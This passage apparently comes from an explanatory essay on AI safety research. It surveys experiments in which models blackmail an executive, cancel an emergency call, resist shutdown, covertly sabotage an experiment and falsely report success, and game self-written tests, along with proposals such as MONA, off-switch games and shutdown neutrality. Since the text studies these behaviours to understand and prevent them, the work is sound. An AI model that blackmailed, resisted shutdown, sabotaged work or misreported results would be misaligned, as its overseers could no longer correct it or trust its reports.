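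METR says the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out what determined their score, though other accounts give a different motive. If METR is right, this matches an early step in the argument about the box and the camera, and the agents pursued it through many actions, most of which couldn't have raised a score by themselves. But an agent might investigate a scorer simply to find out what the task requires, without wanting permanent control of it. The incident is good evidence that a flawed evaluation can now lead to long, coordinated activity outside the task, but much weaker evidence that the agents had a goal that would have outlasted the test.

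## Language-model agents that are given a goal

Companies usually take a general language model, write its goal in a prompt and connect it to tools, rather than train a model from scratch for a single job. The server company could tell a model to keep the website up until the end of the year. If the model then blocked staff from logging in, the cause might be the goal, the company's wording of it, or tendencies the model had before it was given the prompt. Researchers can partly separate these causes by changing the prompt while keeping the same model.

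### Blackmail under different conditions

In 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, the model handles email for a fictional company. It reads that an executive is about to shut it down and replace it, and that he is having an affair. Some versions add a goal conflict, in which the prompt gives the model a goal, such as serving American interests, that its replacement won't share. In a second, deliberately unrealistic scenario, the executive is trapped in a dangerously hot server room, and the model can cancel the call to emergency services.

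Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, his summary of the research, gives rates from 100 runs per model:

| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

The emergency scenario combined a goal conflict with a threat of replacement, but Claude Sonnet 4 cancelled the call in only 22 per cent of runs, GPT-4.5 in 7 per cent and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. The conditions in the prompt alone therefore don't determine the behaviour.

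The researchers also ran a control in which the prompt gave the models no motive for letting the executive die. They left out any model that cancelled the call in more than 1 per cent of control runs, so the low control rates are partly a result of selection. But selection doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1's cancellation rate rose from at most 1 per cent to 94 per cent when the prompt supplied a motive.

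Anthropic reported that either a goal conflict or a threat of replacement alone could produce harmful behaviour. In one test of the threat alone, the model had no assigned goal and read in emails that its replacement had the same priorities and performed better. An agent that valued itself only as a means to its objective should have favoured this replacement, but most models still resorted to blackmail. According to a passage from the research, quoted in the discussion of *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, some reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted the claim about the replacement, and some asserted that self-preservation was critical. The first two are instrumental arguments based on poor or unverified premises, while the third treats survival as a goal in itself. Anthropic couldn't tell how much each contributed.

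The scenarios also steered the models towards harm. The researchers had closed off the ethical ways to reach the goal, and they acknowledged that putting the affair next to the shutdown plan might have prompted the models to use the affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when its written reasoning stated that the situation was real, so it probably didn't blackmail because it suspected a test. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

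### What retraining revealed

A year later, in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) traced much of the behaviour to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations without tools. They think that a model in an unfamiliar agentic scenario treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts the way its pretraining text suggests an AI would.

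In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the prompt called the AI Claude than when it gave the AI another name. The name doesn't change which actions serve a goal, so instrumental reasoning alone can't explain the difference.

The researchers then trained the model on different kinds of examples and measured its average rate of misbehaviour across three test scenarios. Examples in which an AI declined a similar temptation reduced the rate from 22 to 15 per cent, and examples in which it also explained its values reduced it to about 3 per cent. A small set of conversations in which the model only advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked about as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times its size. The training changed what else the model cared about, or which character it played, but blackmail was no less useful for achieving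 the assigned goals.

The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the evaluation. These scores are limited evidence of how the models behave in other situations, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more than later models in situations unlike its training.

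New scenarios still produce failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory. In the message history, the model had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one, it replaced the required data with zeros and reported success. The other 11 models all sometimes interfered openly, but only Kimi K2.6 also interfered covertly, in one of 20 runs.

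Nobody had instructed Gemini to stop the experiment. The aim came from the objection the researchers had written into its message history, and perhaps from values the model already had. The researchers had used Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models to search for a scenario that would produce failures, so they warn against using the rates to rank models.

### Changing the prompt and keeping the model

Yufei He and colleagues designed the InstrumentalEval benchmark in 2025 to compare models trained by direct reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human feedback. They expected the first group to pursue instrumental goals more often. The benchmark has 76 written scenarios in six categories, including shutdown evasion, self-replication and deception. A language model judges each answer. Comparing finished models is a weak test of the training method's effect, because the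 models also differ in size, data and safety training. A stronger test would train copies of one pretrained model in the two ways.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, used the same scenarios for a different question, and kept each model fixed while he changed a short text at the end of the prompt. One version told the model to put uninterrupted completion of its objective first and preserve its ability to act. The other demanded openness and forbade behaviour such as resisting shutdown. He tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, at three stages of training:

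| Qwen3 model | Instrumental answers with the encouraging text | With the forbidding text |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, pretrained only | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B, trained to follow instructions | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B, trained for long reasoning | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B, pretrained only | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B, trained to follow instructions | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B, trained for long reasoning | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The prompt clearly caused these differences. But the encouraging text nearly tells the models to show the behaviour that the judge scores, so a high score may mostly reflect obedience. Because one text encourages the behaviour and the other discourages it, the gap between them doesn't show what the models would do with an ordinary goal and neither text. The judge also counted an answer as instrumental if it only proposed or endorsed such a strategy, which is easier than carrying one out. The difference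 between 2.8 and 4.2 per cent comes to about one answer, and Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from gaps that small.

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave five agents tools and a harmless short task in 400 scenarios. They varied several factors separately, including whether the prompt added a long-term goal and whether it threatened consequences for failure. The long-term goal had the strongest effect on how often the agents schemed, or covertly pursued an aim nobody had approved.

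The researchers took the added goals from a list of power-seeking motives, such as self-preservation and gaining influence. An agent told to preserve itself doesn't have to work out that survival would help it achieve something else. The experiment therefore shows that agents will covertly pursue a long-term goal from a prompt, but not how often an ordinary goal, such as keeping a website up, would lead them to do the same. The researchers also kept only scenarios in which at least one model schemed, so the overall rates would overstate how common scheming is.

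### Two readings of the shutdown tests

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would let themselves be shut down partway through a series of maths problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

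*Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) reports a reanalysis by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team built a similar test, in which a model learns partway through a set of problems that asking for the next one will shut it down. They ran each version 1,000 times and counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem.

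| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over the problems | 100% |
| Same instruction, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the problems | 100% |

The first figure overstates resistance, because the strict definition counted a model as resisting if it tried to hand in its answers early. The pattern still fits the conditions under which a system has reason to protect itself. In the first version, the model's objective depended on finishing the problems, and shutdown would prevent that. The precedence instruction gave the model a priority above finishing, and moving the shutdown to the end left it nothing to finish. A model with a strong desire to survive should have resisted in the last two versions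 too, but this one didn't. With the precedence instruction, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully.

Many of the models' written thoughts suggest that confusion about the task also influenced their behaviour. Gemini's thoughts included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in a third of its non-compliant runs without advance instructions, and in 89 per cent of the smaller number of non-compliant runs after an instruction to allow shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the tests are better evidence of accidents from unclear instructions than of a model with its own agenda, though they don't rule out a mild preference for survival.

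Palisade's researchers reply that they never attributed the behaviour to a general survival drive, and they agree that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of it. They also point out that some of the models they tested still resisted shutdown even when told to give it precedence over all other instructions. They argue that people can find a prompt to remove almost any behaviour if they search long enough, so finding one doesn't settle why the behaviour occurred.

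Participants in the discussion of the DeepMind post disagree about how reassuring the effect of clear instructions is. One side argues that when a model works out that shutdown would interrupt its task, it is reasoning exactly as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. The model could repeat that reasoning with every new goal, without having any lasting goal of its own, and nobody can list every harmful means in a prompt. The other side replies that if developers can set a model's goal in each session, they can also add a rule that overrides it, such as never doing anything its developers would object to if they fully understood it. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a general rule like this would stop means that nobody had mentioned. A precise rule about shutdown worked well in the DeepMind tests, but they didn't test a general one in this way.

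### Agents that lose the goal

An agent can also drift away from a long-term goal given in its prompt. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They had agents manage a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The agents then received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but did not order them to switch. The drift score is how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share is 80 per cent without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.2.

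Given a plainly worded goal, four 2024 models scored 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Reminding the agent that this was its only goal nearly eliminated the drift.

The reminder worked less well when the agents had to change course. In a further test, the prompt told them to pursue profit for a time as a means of reducing emissions, then return to the original goal. The longer they had pursued profit, the more they tended to continue. Failing to sell old investments was a more common error than buying new ones of the wrong kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most reliable agent, never bought the wrong kind in 240 runs, but it too kept many old investments in the hardest version of the test.

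The agents seem to have drifted because they copied their own earlier actions. Their behavior resembles that of the agent in the key-and-chest game, which came to treat a means as its goal, but the cause appears to be different. The agents drifted much less when the researchers replaced the profit-seeking history with equally long meaningless text in a single message. When the researchers kept the investments but cleared the history, drift no longer increased with the length of the profit-seeking phase. The researchers also filled the history with nonsense replies, and agents copied these more as their number grew, though most of the correlations between this copying and the original drift weren't statistically significant.

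Newer models drift much less under direct pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when they were given a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the versions of the investment test. After a long profit-or-emissions switch, other models often identified the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old investments.

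Drift makes an agent less likely to carry out a plan that takes months, whether the plan is useful or harmful, but it doesn't make the agent safe. If one agent starts to treat access to more servers as its aim, another agent that continues its work may adopt that aim from the record of it. Menon and colleagues also warn that agents that hold firmly to a goal may be harder to correct, so eliminating drift removes one of the current limits on dangerous plans.

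### Whether failures point in one direction

If a model keeps making the same harmful choice, it may be pursuing a wrong goal. If it makes a different mistake each time, a wrong goal is a poor explanation. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the difference by running a model many times on the same task and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

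Bias is how far the average result lies from the correct one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. Suppose a model writes a program that scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. A model that always fails has an error of 1, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that passes half the time has an error of 0.5, and 0.25 of that is variance, so its incoherence is 50 per cent.

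The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder tasks could explain part of this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were more incoherent, even though they scored about as well as the shorter ones.

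That comparison matters because incoherence can also rise when a model improves. In the example with a single test, a model that passes 90 per cent of the time has an incoherence of 90 per cent, although it rarely fails. As Qwen3 models got larger, they became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear.

Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced systems on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They mostly tested tasks with a known right answer and a sound objective, and their evidence supports this claim best for such tasks. They worry that with a badly specified objective, a capable model's remaining errors would come mainly from bias. Varied behaviour can also serve a single goal. For example, a server system might block a login in one run and exaggerate a risk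 in another, both to avoid being shut down. Researchers would therefore need to measure whether the system stayed on, as well as what it did.

### Longer tasks in practice

Models can now complete much longer tasks despite their incoherence. In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure reliably. The figure refers to how long the tasks would take a skilled person. It doesn't measure how long the model runs or whether it would keep pursuing a goal after finishing a task.

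Agents in real use have also begun to act against people. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. When a volunteer who maintains the program rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. The agent treated his decision as an obstacle to its task, much as the models in the shutdown tests treated the notice. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model built for long tasks that had broken its instructions by posting publicly. This is evidence that the instructions failed to restrain the model, but it doesn't by itself show that the model was protecting itself or pursuing anything beyond its assigned task.

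## Objectives designed to remove long-horizon incentives

Instructions and safety training are meant to stop a system from acting on an incentive to pursue long, harmful plans. Designers can also choose an objective that doesn't create that incentive. Context swapping, quantilization and weaker optimisation make such plans less likely, but the plans would still serve the objective. To remove the incentive altogether, designers have to eliminate one of the conditions that create it. They can exclude later outcomes from the objective, ensure that a shutdown wouldn't lower the system's score on its objective, or build a system that only answers questions.

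### Approval in place of results

In a 2014 essay, *Approval-directed agents*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest if she thought about it at length. The engineer's scoring of commands is a simple version of this. Christiano argued that mistakes are easier to correct in such an agent than in one with a fixed goal, because the overseer can give a low rating to any action that would interfere with a correction, even if nobody had thought to forbid it. The agent's usefulness depends on how well she can judge its actions, so he suggested that other AI systems could help her.

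MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", turns a similar idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at step i with

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace this sum with

(immediate reward at step i) + (overseer's approval at step i)

The overseer's approval of an action is her forecast of how useful it will be later. Training is short-sighted because it credits the action only with its immediate reward and this approval, not with anything that happens afterwards. The overseer can look as far ahead as she likes when she makes the forecast.

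Suppose the server system can do one of three things on Monday, each of which would reduce that day's uptime by an hour. It can make a backup, ask for permission to edit the monitoring records, or carry out an unusual repair whose benefit the engineer doesn't see. The permission would let it delete the record of a five-hour outage on Friday.

| Monday's action | Reward on Monday | Engineer's forecast | Reward later in the week | Credit under MONA | Credit under ordinary training |
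|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | −1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Request for permission | −1 | 0 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Unusual repair | −1 | 0 | 8 | −1 | 7 |

Ordinary training without discounting teaches the system all three actions, while MONA teaches it only the backup. The engineer doesn't have to detect the system's plan to falsify the records, because she gives no approval to a request she sees no use for. For the same reason, the system doesn't learn the repair, which was the best of the three actions.

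### What the theorem rules out

Farquhar and colleagues prove their main result with the causal diagrams that Everitt and colleagues used to find control incentives. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a path leads from the present action through each later state to a later reward, and all of these rewards count toward the objective, so the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA, the paths that count end at the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent has a control incentive over these two and the state its action directly produces, but not over anything later.

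A server system trained in this way gains nothing from being able to run in March. But it can still gain from influencing the engineer's opinion of today's command, for example by describing a risky command as routine. The theorem also requires the approval to be independent of what happens next. If later events affect the engineer's score, the diagram needs another arrow, and the control incentives return.

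Removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't guarantee that it never occurs. A myopic system could begin a long reward hack by accident if the first step also earns a high immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than searching for such hacks, since few long plans that fool an overseer are likely to look good at every step. They also give a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A longer horizon therefore doesn't always bring a higher return, which makes it hard to prove general results about how much each extra step reduces safety.

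### Easy tests and a blocked camera

The researchers compared the two methods on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. For each programming problem, the model wrote ten tests and then a program. Another language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of Gemini's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to make much difference.

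Ordinary training rewarded tests based on the program's later score, so it favoured tests that were easy to pass. After about 500 steps of this training, the model was asked to write a program that sorts a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list.

The researchers ran each method ten times with different random seeds. Ordinary training produced higher measured reward, but programs from MONA-trained models did better on a separate set of good tests. Both methods used the same scores and differed only in which actions received credit for them. Models trained with both methods tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

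This is good evidence that crediting early steps with later rewards caused the hack. It is weaker evidence that the approval taught the model anything about good tests, because ten copies of one correct test could score as well as ten different ones. At the start of training, the model's tests were usually correct but somewhat narrow. Ordinary training then rewarded it for narrowing them further, and MONA did not. A model that began by repeating one test might have continued to do so under either method.

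The *Camera Dropbox* experiment used a much simpler agent, which moved boxes around a four-by-four grid. It received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the episode when it detected one going in. By first blocking the camera with one box, the agent could get both into the hole. Even if this took 20 steps, the agent would earn 1.80, compared with 0.92 for pushing in a single box in eight steps.

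Because the grid is small, the researchers could calculate the agent's behaviour for every optimisation horizon from one step to the whole episode. When the approval was accurate, an agent with a one-step horizon pushed in one box, as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Designers would therefore need a horizon long enough to make up for the overseer's mistakes but short enough that the agent doesn't block the camera.

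How long the horizon can be before the agent uses a hack depends on how many steps the hack takes. If blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could have a longer horizon without doing it. Designers of a real system wouldn't know the length of the shortest hack, so they would have to choose a cautious horizon and accept worse performance.

In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA made it stop. The method can therefore remove a hack that an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering one. An experiment with two bidding agents was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning auctions at very low prices, but no stable collusion developed, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would prevent it.

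### Why the approval mustn't come from results

To check her forecasts against what actually happens, the engineer might judge Monday's request by running a second, fixed copy of the system in a simulator until Friday and checking the recorded uptime. If the copy uses the permission to delete the outage from the record, the request gets an approval of 5. The training is still myopic, but it now rewards the request that makes the hack possible. In an experiment on loan decisions, ordinary training taught a model to pass on forbidden information in disguise. MONA did not, but the model learned to do this again when the researchers based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy.

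Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways for the overseer to decide how much to approve of an action. She could ask only whether it would help her finish the task herself, which is very safe but limits the system to plans she could carry out. She could instead predict how useful the action will be if the system carries on, without watching what it does next. A prediction market might give better forecasts, but traders who bet on recorded uptime could notice that editing the records would raise it, and bid up the request without telling her why. If she runs the whole plan in the real world and scores each action by the final reward, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

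Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy for the original reward if the approval equals the future reward that the best policy would collect. Myopic training therefore needn't limit performance, but approval that perfectly forecasts a flawed reward has the same flaw. For example, an engineer who correctly forecast the recorded uptime would give the request a score of 5. Her approval has to reflect what she wants to happen, which may differ from what the monitor shows.

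MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. A longer plan can also become a single-step hack if steps are too large. The server system could write one script that asks for permission, waits until Friday and deletes the record. If the company counts running the script as one step, only the engineer's reading of the script can stop the plan. Steps therefore have to be small enough for her to judge, which could mean very small steps for a very capable system.

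Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they would try better monitoring first. The systems it was developed for would also lose the most performance, because an overseer would mark down good actions that they didn't understand, such as AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol.

### Approval from a learned overseer

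In the grid world, the approval came from a policy the researchers had calculated using the correct reward, which a real overseer doesn't have. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this policy with two simple classifiers trained on examples of the agent's behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended result, and the other estimated the probability that it would lead to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

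| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with correct approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released, so they aren't an independent replication. Heath's own runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. An agent that usually fails to get one box into the hole has little chance of getting two in, and Heath accepts that the absence of hacking may reflect poor training. It is still unknown whether a learned overseer would prevent a competent agent from hacking.

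### The case against myopic training

Richard Ngo questioned the whole approach in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). A myopic agent can do useful long-term work only if its reward already contains an estimate of each action's long-term value. Estimating this value in advance is much harder than looking at the results, and Ngo found no clear safety gain to justify the difficulty. A supervisor who can foresee that an action will do harm could also penalise it in ordinary training, while the approval of one who can't may be just as mistaken as a reward for results.

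The main reply is that the engineer's failure to foresee something has different effects under the two methods. She doesn't realise what the system could do with permission to edit the records. Under MONA, the system's request for this permission gets no credit because she sees no use for it. Under ordinary training, the request gets credit on Friday for a result she wrongly believes is good, unless she discovers the trick. Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA with Farquhar and colleagues, pointed out a similar distinction to Ngo, who then edited his post to separate rewarding an action for its predicted consequences from reinforcing it through later rewards.

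This reply works for plans that look useless or strange to the overseer, but not for plans that look helpful. If the system says it needs the permission to correct a formatting error, the engineer may give the request a high score, and MONA will then reinforce it. The safety that MONA adds depends on how often harmful plans need a step that the system can't make look worthwhile.

Ngo also doubted that a myopic reward would produce a myopic system, because the trained network might still reason about the long term and pursue goals it acquired in some other way. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and note that a language model with a lasting character might carry out reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

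### Deferring to someone who knows better

Designers can also let later outcomes count but leave the system uncertain about how to value them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot whose objective is whatever a particular person values, although it doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

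Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If she knows the action's value and stops it whenever it is bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the off switch alone. This breaks the condition that the system serves the objective better than its replacement would. An informed person pressing the switch is evidence that stopping better serves the robot's own objective.

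The gain comes entirely from her knowledge. If she flipped a coin to decide, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the robot would do better to act at once. It also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for an informed person | Gain from waiting | Error rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
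| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The last column applies when she is equally likely to misjudge good and bad actions. With an error rate of e, waiting at 60 per cent confidence is worth 6 − 10e. When e is 0.4, this equals 2, the same as acting without waiting. In this example, the robot should wait only if she makes mistakes less often than it would acting on its own judgement. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and does worse if she might make a mistake.

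Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that the robot never does worse by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and does strictly better if it thinks that the action could be either good or bad. They also allow for a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

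σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that she allows the action, π′ is how fast this probability rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules what the robot would have done. The first term is what the robot gains because her decision depends on the action's value, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so nobody would want the car to offer the child an off switch.

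Designers can't solve this by making the system as uncertain as possible. In the researchers' simulations, a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Justified uncertainty may not last. A server system that watches the staff for a year will learn a good deal about what they want, which will weaken its reason to defer. The model also assumes that the robot can learn only from the person's decision. A robot that could get the same information another way might disable the switch, get the information, and then decide for itself.

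A further difficulty arises when each side knows something the other doesn't, as in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). Suppose the server system can restart a database. Half the time, it sees a log entry showing that a restart is safe and worth 3. Otherwise, the restart is worth −10 if an engineer is moving data and 10 if she isn't. She moves data half the time. Only she knows when she is doing so, and she can't see the log entry.

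If the system always asks, she refuses whenever she is moving data, because a restart would then be worth −3.5 on average. Always asking is worth 3.25. If the system instead restarts without asking when it has seen the log entry, and asks otherwise, the value rises to 4. So the system bypasses her even though they share an objective and she makes no mistakes with the information she has. Showing her the log entry would solve the problem here, but a system that reads millions of entries can't show her everything it knows.

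### Removing the preference for running longer

Another approach is to compensate the system for being shut down. The server system loses five hours of uptime in the week in March, so the company could add five hours to the system's score if the staff switch it off. The amount has to be exact, because the system would still gain by blocking the shutdown if the bonus were four hours, and would gain by causing one if it were six, perhaps by raising a false alarm. Soares and colleagues studied this kind of correction in *Corrigibility* (2015). The correction gives the system no reason to keep its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that at best it makes a robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

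Thornley's theorems show why such a balance is hard to maintain. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they assume, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which options are available. They also assume that the agent neither likes nor dislikes trying to influence the shutdown button for its own sake, so it judges any attempt by the results it expects. It will try to prevent shutdown if it expects to achieve more by running, and to cause shutdown if it expects to achieve more by being off.

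Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. If two futures both end with shutdown on 1 March, the server system would prefer the one with more uptime. It would have no preference between either of these and a future in which it runs until December. He adds a condition called neutrality, under which the agent won't give up anything it values to make one length more likely than another.

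Suppose the staff may switch the system off for good on 1 March, and blocking their login would cost an hour of uptime in January:

| | Leaves the login alone | Blocks the login |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime if it runs until 1 March | 1,410 hours | 1,409 hours |
| Uptime if it runs all year | 8,700 hours | 8,699 hours |
| Chance of shutdown on 1 March | 90% | 10% |
| Expected uptime | 2,139 hours | 7,970 hours |

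A system that maximises expected uptime blocks the login. A neutral system compares the two choices separately for each length. Blocking loses an hour at both lengths, so it leaves the login alone. It can still plan arbitrarily far ahead within each length, so the proposal sacrifices less performance than a short horizon does.

If blocking shutdown had no downside for the system, neutrality wouldn't rule it out. Thornley's case therefore depends on resistance nearly always having some downside. Designers also have to define a future's length carefully. Suppose the system is switched off for a week in March and then runs until December. Measured by the calendar, that future is as long as one without the break, so the system would prefer the one without the break. Counting only the hours the system runs would avoid this.

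Thornley and colleagues train such agents with a reward called DReST, which reduces the reward for a trajectory length each time the agent chooses that length again. In a simplified version, the agent earns 1 for each run in which it performs as well as possible for the length it chose, and that reward is multiplied by 0.9 for every earlier run of the same length. Over ten runs, an agent that always chooses the same length earns about 6.5, while one that chooses between two lengths by tossing a coin averages about 8.0. The agent can't alternate between lengths because it can't remember its earlier runs.

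In 2024, Thornley and his coauthors tested the method on simple agents that collected coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The agents learned to collect coins effectively at each episode length and to choose between lengths at random, which Thornley treats as a sign that an agent has no preference between them. The result shows that a reward function can produce this behavior in a grid world. It is much weaker evidence that a capable system would decline to use resources to delay its shutdown in situations unlike its training.

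### A scientist that doesn't act

While all of these proposals try to make an agent safer, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would rather avoid building one. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they proposed Scientist AI, a predictor with one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses the theories to answer questions.

Both parts keep track of uncertainty. Suppose the company asks for the probability that a command would lock its staff out, and ten theories fit the logs equally well. Nine give a probability of zero and one gives 20 per cent. Relying on any one of the nine would make the command look safe, but the average over all ten is 2 per cent. If the company doesn't accept risks above 1 per cent, it should reject the command.

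Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system this way to help human scientists and as a guardrail that checks the actions of AI agents. A guardrail can block the commands that would lock staff out, but it doesn't remove the agent's incentive to lock them out. The agent then has a reason to look for commands whose harm the guardrail underestimates, so the guardrail's estimates must remain accurate even when the agent is searching for errors in them.

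The drawback of Scientist AI is that someone or something else has to act on its predictions. A company could ask it how likely each of a thousand possible commands is to keep a website up, run the best one automatically, and repeat this every minute. The combined system would then choose actions for their long-term results, even though the predictor had no such objective. People could avoid this by making the decisions themselves, but the work would then go only as fast as they could decide.

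### Prohibiting long-term planning agents

Companies may not choose safer objectives if long-horizon agents are more profitable. In the *Science* article *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should prohibit the most capable of these agents. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal best over a long period. Systems that predict text or maximise approval for each separate action don't fit this definition.

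The argument for a ban, rather than a safety test before release, is that no such test would be reliable. A sufficiently capable agent might recognise the test and behave well during it. Giving the agent a real opportunity to escape human control would be dangerous, since it might take the opportunity, but testers would learn little from a harmless imitation.

The ban would apply only to agents above a capability threshold, so the server system would probably remain legal. Regulators would estimate which resources, such as computing power and pretrained models, are enough to build a dangerous agent, and would control access to them. Developers would have to report how they use these resources. This would let regulators step in before anyone had built such an agent, but if training methods improved, developers could build one with fewer resources than regulators had estimated.

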